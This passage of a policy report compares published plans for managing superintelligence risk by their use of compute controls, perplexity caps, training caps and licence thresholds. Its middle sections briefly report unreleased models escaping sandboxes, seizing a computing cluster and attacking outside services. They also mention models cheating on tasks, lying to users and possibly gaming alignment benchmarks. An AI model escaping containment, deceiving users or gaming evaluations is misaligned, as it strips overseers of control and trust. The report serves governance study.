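# Compute Controls in End-to-End Plans for Navigating Superintelligence

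## What the plans are, and why they turn to chips

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies say they aim to, and some forecasters expect them to succeed within ten years. Researchers who take that prospect seriously worry that people could lose control of ASI, that whoever controls it could seize lasting power, and that rival states could go to war over who builds it first. Since 2024, a handful of groups have published plans for getting the world through these dangers. Nearly all of the plans include rules for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which in practice means specialized chips in data centers.

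An end-to-end plan covers the whole path from the present to a safe outcome with superintelligence. That outcome need not involve building superintelligence soon, or at all. Most AI policy proposals deal with only one stretch of the path. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh complains that people jump between designs for institutions, such as a Manhattan Project for AI or an AI counterpart of the physics laboratory CERN, with little discussion of how the world would get into or out of them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote some passages of one of the plans, suggests asking whether a politician who proposes a data center ban or a job retraining program has any vision of where it all ends up.

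A chip registry is a database of who owns each AI chip and where it is. As a standalone policy, it is good if it is accurate and cheap. An end-to-end plan that includes one must also specify who acts on the data, how many years the data must stay accurate, and what happens to the chips if the governments involved fall out.

A plan that covers the whole path contains more claims that could turn out wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction to one plan was that too many unlikely things had to go right. Hobbhahn then decided that this was due to the problem itself, and that the plan was the best available. Both reactions are reasonable, since the best available plan can still be unlikely to succeed.

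### The plans

The British campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan has three phases. In the first, countries immediately adopt new laws and institutions. ControlAI expects these measures to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years if governments execute them correctly. In the second, international institutions keep geopolitical rivalry and rogue developers from undoing those measures. In the third, scientists work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

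Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, published the essay *Keep the Future Human* on 5 March 2025. Aguirre (2025) wants governments to "close the Gates" to AGI as well as superintelligence, and wants companies to build other kinds of AI instead. He thinks the acute danger lies in systems that combine high capability, high autonomy and great generality, and he would apply lighter rules to a system that lacks one of the three. He leaves open whether people might later choose to build some controllable form of AGI.

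The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. People would keep the AI applications they have now. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, so MIRI's *Summary* sketches a gradual approach. It begins with a joint US–Chinese promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then moves to advance notice of major training runs, and finally to limits that each side can verify.

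The most detailed plan is a story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, released on 9 July 2026. It is a sequel to the group's widely read forecast *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence arrives fast and mostly ends badly, and it describes what governments should do instead. The story runs year by year to 2040, and in it a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, and five co-authors offer this as a recommendation, not a prediction. They assume that the American government chooses wisely, and they try to have everyone else behave realistically. The plan is therefore a fair test of whether China might accept such a deal, but not of whether Washington would offer one.

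Besides these four, there are two looser groups of proposals. The first would put the development of superintelligence under one national government, or several jointly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) studies what an American version would involve. It starts from the premise that espionage and sabotage, above all by the Chinese Communist Party, threaten private AI labs, so much of it concerns the security of data centers, hardware and staff.

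The other group comes from AI developers and their employees, whose recent proposals concern the pace of progress. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, records two from this year. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

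### Plans A, B, C, D and S

People who compare these proposals often use letters popularized by the AI Futures Project. Each letter stands for a strategy, whether or not anyone has written it up. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks the strategies by the political will they require and the time they allow for safety work. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years. Plan B works through the US government and allows one to three years. Plan C allows two to nine months, during which a leading company uses up its head start. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little backing. Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which keeps this order and adds Plan S, for shutdown.

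In the *AI 2040* versions, Plan A is a verified deal in which the US and China, and then most other countries, slow down together and inspect each other's data centers. In Plan B, without a deal, the US government merges the compute and staff of the leading American labs into one project, sabotages its rivals' projects, above all China's, and uses its lead to work on safety. Plan C is a short slowdown by the leading lab, and Plan D is a race at close to full speed. Plan S halts the advance of frontier AI everywhere for at least a few years.

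Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, gave numbers for these strategies in a supplement to the scenario, and Hamamoto reproduces them. "Takeoff" here means the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over from humans.

| Label | Strategy | Takeoff if someone tries it from 2029 | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified deal | about 6 years | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage | about 2–3 years | 8–15% |
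| C | Short slowdown | about 1.1 years | 10–20% |
| D | Race | about 1 year | 25–50% |
| S | Shutdown | no estimate | no separate estimate |

The takeoff figures are Lifland's own medians. The odds are the range across five of the six authors, and a variant of Plan C with domestic regulation gets a further 8–25%. All of these are guesses by people who favor Plan A, and they change with the wording. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, give the authors' odds as 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". In every version, the authors rank the strategy they recommend among the least likely to happen, and the race, which is roughly the present course, as the most likely.

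The letters fit the published plans fairly well. MIRI's agreement and *A Narrow Path* are forms of Plan S, and *Keep the Future Human* comes close to it. A national project that tries to outrun China is Plan B, or becomes Plan B once it turns to sabotage. "Plan A" is ambiguous because it names both a strategy and the AI Futures Project's document.

Plans A and S both begin with a US–Chinese deal, a count of the world's chips and a stop to new training. Plan S then keeps capabilities where they are, a policy known as a halt, while Plan A lets them rise under a ceiling that the parties raise together, known as a controlled climb. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for the halt, but recommends the climb mainly because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so.

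### Compute in numbers

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training creates or improves a model by using chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the weights until the output gets better. Inference runs the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent writes a program. A training run is one very large job, while inference consists of many small jobs, and the compute it needs grows with the number of users and the time a model spends on each problem. Aguirre points out in *How to not build AGI* that the most capable systems now need great amounts of compute for both. The same chips can generally do either, which is convenient for companies but makes it harder to forbid one and allow the other.

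The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. People measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Because chips differ a good deal, people often count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing performance. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI, and 16 of them, roughly the cluster of a well-funded university lab, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

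An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training, so a single chip would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips would need about twelve days, and in practice several times longer, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. MIRI notes that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first.

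Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, but their hardware indicates how much they could use now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest in the world by compute in late 2026. SpaceXAI owns the site, which holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. At full speed, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in two and a half hours and 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much, in about ten days. At a third of that speed, a 10^27 FLOP run would take about a month.

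Sites of this kind are conspicuous. The largest by power, Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws more than 1 gigawatt, enough for a mid-sized city. The 96 data centers in Epoch AI's list have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

### Why chips, and not code or ideas

Someone who wants to slow or steer AI could try to control its chips, data, algorithms, researchers or finished models. Planners settle on chips because the others are so hard to control. Software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can change instantly, and Aguirre observes that none of this is true of hardware. He compares hardware to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to make. Chips can also be counted, so inspectors ought to agree on how many are in a building even though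 they may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

The plans are shaped partly by the fact that a leaked idea can't be made secret again. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues for building more data centers during a slowdown. If AI is to improve at all in those years, the author would rather it improved through bigger training runs than through better algorithms, because a secret project can use a leaked algorithm, whereas guards and inspectors can keep it from getting chips. MIRI has the same worry about leaks but proposes restricting algorithmic research as well as chips.

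Then there is the supply chain. Making an advanced AI chip takes several steps, and at each of them the world depends on very few firms:

- Design. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers.
- Fabrication. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. Intel in the US and SMIC in China are among the few alternatives.
- Lithography. This is the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require.
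- Memory. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data fast enough to keep them busy. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US.

A government that wants to know where new chips go can therefore start with a few companies and a few dozen factories. Alexander calls this part of Plan A easy, since all the relevant firms are in the US, China or what he calls client states. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan might reject that description, and each would have something to bargain with. Still, regulators often oversee more companies and factories than this. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the rules with those for makers of Xanax, who also have to register and accept inspections, and notes that AI chip factories are fewer and have bigger owners.

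Planners can, at least for now, leave the world's billions of laptops and phones out of the controls and concentrate on data centers. Training a model requires chips to exchange data constantly, and small chips with little memory and slow connections lose most of their computing power in the exchange. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that one frontier training run would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. The largest successful training run across separate locations has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centers that their owners could declare.

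The argument has a weakness that the planners recognize. Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and both proxies can become less accurate. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and cheaper chips let the same compute fit into smaller buildings, so a compute limit that works this year will have to come down later. Marsh also warns that China is building its own supply chain, and that each year without a deal adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would eventually have to find.

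## Deciding whether compute carries the plan or supports it

Some plans depend on compute controls far more than others. A quick test is to remove the controls from a plan and ask whether it could still reach its goal. If it couldn't, compute carries the plan, and a mistake in the chip rules would make it fail. If the plan would be slower or weaker but could still work, compute only supports it.

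MIRI's agreement requires compute controls. Without them, no government could tell whether another was still training larger models, so none would have much reason to stop. Plan A also requires them, because the US and China raise their shared ceiling step by step, and each has to see inside the other's data centers to know that the other has stayed below it.

*A Narrow Path* is harder to place because only part of the plan depends on compute. ControlAI wants governments to ban several kinds of AI: systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and systems whose abilities nobody can reliably establish before running them. Inside one country, prosecutors could enforce these bans without counting chips, much as they enforce laws against insider trading, using subpoenas, company records and information from employees. But ControlAI also wants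 to keep AI from becoming generally superhuman, and there it uses compute as a stand-in for general ability, so it would need another measure if compute were unavailable.

Without compute controls, *A Narrow Path* would lose more abroad than at home, because neither the American nor the Chinese government can subpoena engineers in the other's country. Each would have to trust the other to enforce its bans. ControlAI wants nobody anywhere to build superintelligence for 20 years, and the plan needs compute controls as well as bans to achieve that. Still, removing the controls would leave more of *A Narrow Path* intact than of MIRI's agreement or Plan A, and a country that adopted only the bans would gain something.

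Other plans, most of them from AI developers, give compute a smaller job or none.

### OpenAI's limit on ability

In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compared AI with the electrification of rural America, which changed ordinary life as access spread. By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were also proposing limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman ask AI developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

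Many safety researchers trace the danger of losing control to misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. Altman and Brockman warn that AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", however well aligned it is (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Most of the terms are still unspecified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not give a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check it or set a penalty for crossing it. They tie the limit only to whether people can still monitor what the models do. As a precedent, they point to September, when OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment for testing.

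Their preferred measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI's many skills mostly come from one simple process, training a program to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous body of data. If so, perplexity captures much of what makes a model capable.

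A language model reads text in small pieces, each a word or part of one, and gives every possible next piece a probability. To test it, developers take text that the model has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each piece that really came next. Suppose three pieces in a row had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprise of each piece is the base-2 logarithm of its probability with the minus sign removed, so here the surprises are 1, 2 and 3. Their average, 2, is the loss:

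loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂(pᵢ), and perplexity = 2^loss

where N is the number of pieces and pᵢ the probability the model gave to piece i. In the example, perplexity is 4, which means that the model was as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. The loss also measures compression, since this text would take about two bits per piece to store. Developers often use natural logarithms, which changes the units of the loss but not the perplexity.

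Pachocki published the scores of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of the company's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, analyzed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

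A compute cap limits the computation used to train a model, while a perplexity cap limits how well the trained model can predict text. Regulators have to keep lowering a compute cap as algorithms improve, but they can leave a perplexity cap unchanged. Under a perplexity cap, a developer whose new algorithm gets twice as much from each FLOP reaches the same limit with half the chips and has to stop there. One commenter in Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) prefers perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

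Compute is easier to check than perplexity, though. An inspector can count chips and work out the largest training run they allow without seeing any of the company's software. To get a perplexity score, someone must run the model on an agreed text that the developer hasn't trained on, so an undeclared model has no score. Mowshowitz adds that the score varies with the data, the training method and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces), which makes companies hard to compare.

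Perplexity also leaves out a large part of training, because it measures a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the second stage, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it toward whatever scored well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this in his reply of 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's loss figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, sums up two of them. Developers under a cap would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

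Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap equals more than a year of progress at the frontier.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov fitted a line to 19 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap, with an uncertainty range of 35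 to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to the leading companies' closed models. If a cap left reinforcement learning as one of the few ways to improve models, companies would put more into it than they did in Ivanov's sample, and the cap would slow them less.

Developers could also cheat. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite however capable it was. A real evasion would be subtler, but a company would need only a modest distortion to evade a limit. Nobody knows where to set the limit, either. Mowshowitz quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, an objection that also applies to FLOP.

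A perplexity cap would therefore slow the developers who followed it, perhaps by half, but not stop them. Ivanov thinks halving the pace could even be right. OpenAI's proposal places no requirements on compute, which is reasonable among companies that already give outside evaluators access. A rival government would also want to know about undeclared models, and the most obvious way to find them is to look for the chips that could train them.

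### Anthropic's lead over China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), released in May, is a plan in which chips matter a great deal, but as an advantage over China. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, the US leads China by 12 to 24 months after tightening its export controls on chips, making it harder for Chinese companies to train on the outputs of American models (a practice called distillation), and speeding up the use of AI in democracies. In the other, American policymakers leave the loopholes open, and Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead.

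The case rests on a gap in chip supply. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured by total processing performance. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter rules, the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Some critics think scarcity will push Chinese researchers toward more efficient algorithms. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms takes experiments that need compute, so the country with more chips should pull ahead on algorithms too.

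That answer is sound for research as a whole but weaker for any one model. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, often far less. His post appears in the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Ten thousand H100 chips, less than 1% of what Colossus 2 holds, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months at full speed. Export controls can keep China from running as many experiments or serving as many customers as the US, but they are unlikely to stop a determined Chinese company from completing a single training run of that size.

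Anthropic wants the US to lead partly for safety reasons. In a close race, it argues, companies on both sides release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate. As evidence of weaker safety practices in China, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreaking technique, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best while the US is well ahead, but Chinese officials may see less reason to talk to a country that is trying to hold theirs back.

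Without export controls, Anthropic's scenario of a commanding lead disappears, so compute carries this plan as it does MIRI's. The plans differ in whom the controls bind. Tighter export controls would limit Chinese developers but leave American ones, including Anthropic, free to train models as large as they like. A company or government with a lead would still have to decide whether to use it for safety work or to get further ahead.

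### Pacing automated research

By September 2026, company leaders were talking about slowing down. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that they called for "pacing the frontier", with embedded evaluators as the first step, and that companies promised outsiders employee-like access to their training and testing. Their employees had already asked, in the open letter of July 2026, for the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would require. Constantin counts 1,134 signatories, and later counts exceed 1,300.

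The letter is about automated AI research and development (AI R&D), in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments and choose the ideas for the next generation of AI. The signatories think that companies are close to automating all of it, that doing so would be dangerous, and that governments should have the option of slowing it down. They give little argument for these claims. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has since examined each of them.

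Some evidence supports the claim that full automation of AI R&D is near. The length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI R&D fully by 2028. METR forecasts, from a simple model, that AI will do over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. But as of August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup in general capabilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early "No", based on a test called InnovationEval. That answer is compatible with both forecasts, though it makes 2028 look ambitious.

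IFP finds the dangers plausible but hard to measure. Faster research could bring new abilities in hacking or biology before anyone has built defenses, or give one company a model far better than anything the public can use. It could also move too fast for the people who are supposed to oversee it. In July, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

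IFP's version of pacing is milder than slowing AI as a whole. Experts would identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, making models safer, or making society more resilient. IFP says progress under this plan could still be much faster than it is today.

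Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations, and several concern compute. IFP wants the government and industry to build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data center, so that the tools for checking compliance with a future deal exist before anyone needs them. It wants intelligence agencies to learn to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help, and Congress to close gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It also wants more American data centers and the electricity to run them, and it regards a proposed ban on AI data centers as the kind of draconian measure officials might adopt if unprepared.

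Without its compute measures, IFP's report would still contain transparency laws, better defenses against hackers and pandemics, and a government testing center with a budget of at least $84 million a year, but it would lose the option of a verified slowdown with China. The plan holds compute in reserve for that option and builds a lead in the meantime. That is a sensible hedge for a government that is unsure whether it will ever need to slow AI down, but the report offers no route to a safe outcome if it does. The government would still need a threshold and a foreign government that will respect it.

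Somebody would also have to check that companies had moved their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests how. Larsen is the lead author of *AI 2040*, but this proposal would require much less of governments than Plan A does. Each company would log everything its chips do, sort the work into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. In one illustration, research on capabilities takes about two thirds of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it, while the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

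Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company keeps all its chips and can train models of any size. Separating safety research from capabilities research is difficult because much safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen count anything with a capability benefit as capabilities research, which closes an obvious loophole but would penalize some useful safety work. They concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They think auditors could hold the error to about 6% with further measures.

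### Putting alignment first

Some planners put most of their effort into making AI trustworthy while development continues. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) is one such plan, and it concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, it proposes testing models for dangerous abilities, restricting access to them and protecting the models' weights from theft. Against misalignment, it proposes training models under better supervision, with AI systems helping people judge answers they could not judge alone. It also proposes monitoring the finished model as if it were an untrustworthy employee, in case the training has failed. The plan includes security around data centers and models but no cap on compute.

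Developers' published safety frameworks rest on similar ideas. In a typical framework, a company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and commits to certain protections once a model comes close to having them. The amount of compute used in a training run is at most a cue to test for those abilities again.

The plan then depends on the tests. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who analyzed OpenAI's perplexity figures, doubts that the tests are ready. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and that companies may simply have taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She thinks talk of verifying and auditing has outpaced the science. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, is more hopeful.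 It wants developers to make specific safety claims for embedded evaluators to confirm or refute. But it warns that the evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if executives ignore their findings.

Counting FLOP requires no theory of a model's goals. An alignment-first plan gives up that advantage to measure something closer to the real concern.

Plan C, a more ambitious variant, is to slow down briefly near the point of danger and use AI to work on alignment. Some evidence supports it. IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. Small slowdowns have already happened. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents this year.

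Plan C needs a lead, because a company whose rival is two weeks behind gains only two weeks by pausing. It also needs good security, since a thief who copies the weights erases the lead. And it needs plenty of chips to run the AIs that do the research, so a strict cap on compute could hinder it. People might struggle to check the results, because a proof that a more capable system will stay loyal is harder to grade than a score on a well-defined problem. If the AI doing the research is itself misaligned, it might hand over work that only looks right.

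### Why planners leave compute in the background, and MIRI's answer

Strong compute controls have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list several for their own agreement: people would go without beneficial AI capabilities, the US would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would take losses, and inspections could leak secrets. They also see some risk of abuse by authoritarian governments, though less than on the present course. A plan that asks companies to publish a score or let in evaluators has far smaller drawbacks and can begin without a treaty. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves within two weeks of each other without having to wait for a government.

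Other planners doubt that a model's training FLOP shows how dangerous it is. McCandlish's figure is the best recent evidence for their view. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the year's Claude models, including some of the most capable models in the world. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 also supports their view, since most of it came after pretraining. Regulators can count the compute used in reinforcement learning too, but they would still not know how much ability it had added. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they set their limit at a hundredth of 10^26 FLOP and restrict research into better algorithms.

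A different objection is that planners are too worried about superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on model capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving fast and take automated AI research seriously, but they do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They call societal resilience, meaning the ability of institutions to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defense against AI risks. Someone who holds this view would fund hospitals, software security and public institutions before a registry of chips. Most of that spending would be worthwhile even if the view is wrong about superintelligence, although it would do little against a system that had escaped human control.

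MIRI's reply to all of these is that the less demanding plans do not stop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to align it, including the regulators and standards bodies who would have to approve it under other plans. They point out that developers have failed at easier problems, such as stopping users from talking today's models into producing forbidden output and stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. If the US alone paused, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a US–Chinese deal that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far beyond what governments accept from nuclear power, where they guard against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

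This reply is hard to answer for anyone who shares MIRI's estimate of how difficult alignment is. If the problem takes decades, it makes little difference whether a lead lasts six months or Anthropic's 24, and a cap that halves the pace of progress only postpones the outcome. If AIs can instead solve most of the problem in a year or two, a lead and good security could be enough, and MIRI's halt would give up decades of benefits for little gain. Current evidence does not settle which estimate is right. An AI that does well on a bounded research problem is encouraging, but the problems that worry MIRI appear only in systems nobody has built.

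Altman and Brockman have conceded part of MIRI's case by saying that aligned AI could still be beyond human control. If they are right, a limit would still be needed after alignment was solved, and it would have to bind every developer, including those who never agreed to it. OpenAI's plan does not yet have a way of enforcing such a limit. Compute controls are the most developed option, and anyone who adopts them has to decide how much training to allow.

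## Setting training caps and licence thresholds

A training-compute cap is the number of FLOP above which nobody may train a model. A licence threshold is the level of compute above which a developer needs official approval to train a model, or a company needs approval to run a data center. In the published plans, caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP and thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. The figures vary partly because of disagreement about danger and partly because the plans count different operations.

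### What to count

Caps and thresholds need to define FLOP, because chips calculate faster with short, rough numbers than with long, precise ones. The H100 performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft written with Akash Wasil, counts only operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training in 16 or 8 bits, so a company could argue that the treaty barely applied to it.

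*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a later draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, closely resembles the agreement by Scher and colleagues but has a better rule for counting operations. It would count either the operations the developer performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

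Drafters also have to decide which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised regulators to count only pretraining, because scaling laws (the measured relationships between compute and performance) describe that stage and because regulators would not have to measure again every time somebody adjusted a model. This advice was sensible in May 2024, but developers now get so much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning that counting only pretraining would leave out much of what regulators want to know.

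The book's draft treaty counts every stage of training and adds a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which it defines as any training after the first stage, including further training of models that existed before the treaty. If pre-treaty models were exempt, a company with a 10^26 FLOP model could add another 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and get a model far more capable than a new one trained with 10^24 FLOP. But the cap applies to each run, not to a model's whole history. Read literally, it would let a developer put a model through a dozen runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which together exceed 10^23, without reporting any of them.

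In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre counts every calculation that could have affected a model's output, tracing back until he reaches material that a person has significantly changed. A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes the FLOP of the model it started from, and a distilled model's total includes the FLOP of its larger teacher. For example, a student that took 10^24 FLOP to train, with a teacher of 3 × 10^26, would count as slightly more than 3 × 10^26. Discarded attempts don't count.

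This prevents the most obvious way of evading a cap, but it would be very hard to audit. Chatbots wrote much of the text now on the web, so on a strict reading, the compute of all those chatbots would count toward the total for any model trained on web text. Aguirre proposes starting with quarterly good-faith estimates and moving toward totals backed by cryptographic proof.

Planners also set limits in FLOP per second. Officials can apply these before any training starts, because they depend only on which chips a building contains. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for lawmakers, proposes a licence for cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 FLOP per second. That is about 100 H100 chips, which cost roughly $3 million at 2025 prices. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Aguirre sets a threshold of 10^18, above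 which a cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor would by default be the company that sold the chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^20 for single data centers with fast internal networks, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

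Only Aguirre limits how fast a finished AI may run. His inference cap is also 10^20 FLOP per second, the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips, and it applies to an AI system together with any networks connected to it. The cap presumably does not apply to a company's total usage across millions of separate customers. It is meant to prevent a single system from becoming dangerous by doing so much thinking at once.

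MIRI proposes no cap on inference, because it wants to stop AI development earlier. Scher and colleagues argue that if somebody trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control inference as well as training, and that controls on inference are more invasive. A planner who allows larger training runs therefore has more reason to limit inference, as Aguirre does.

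### Where the plans draw the line

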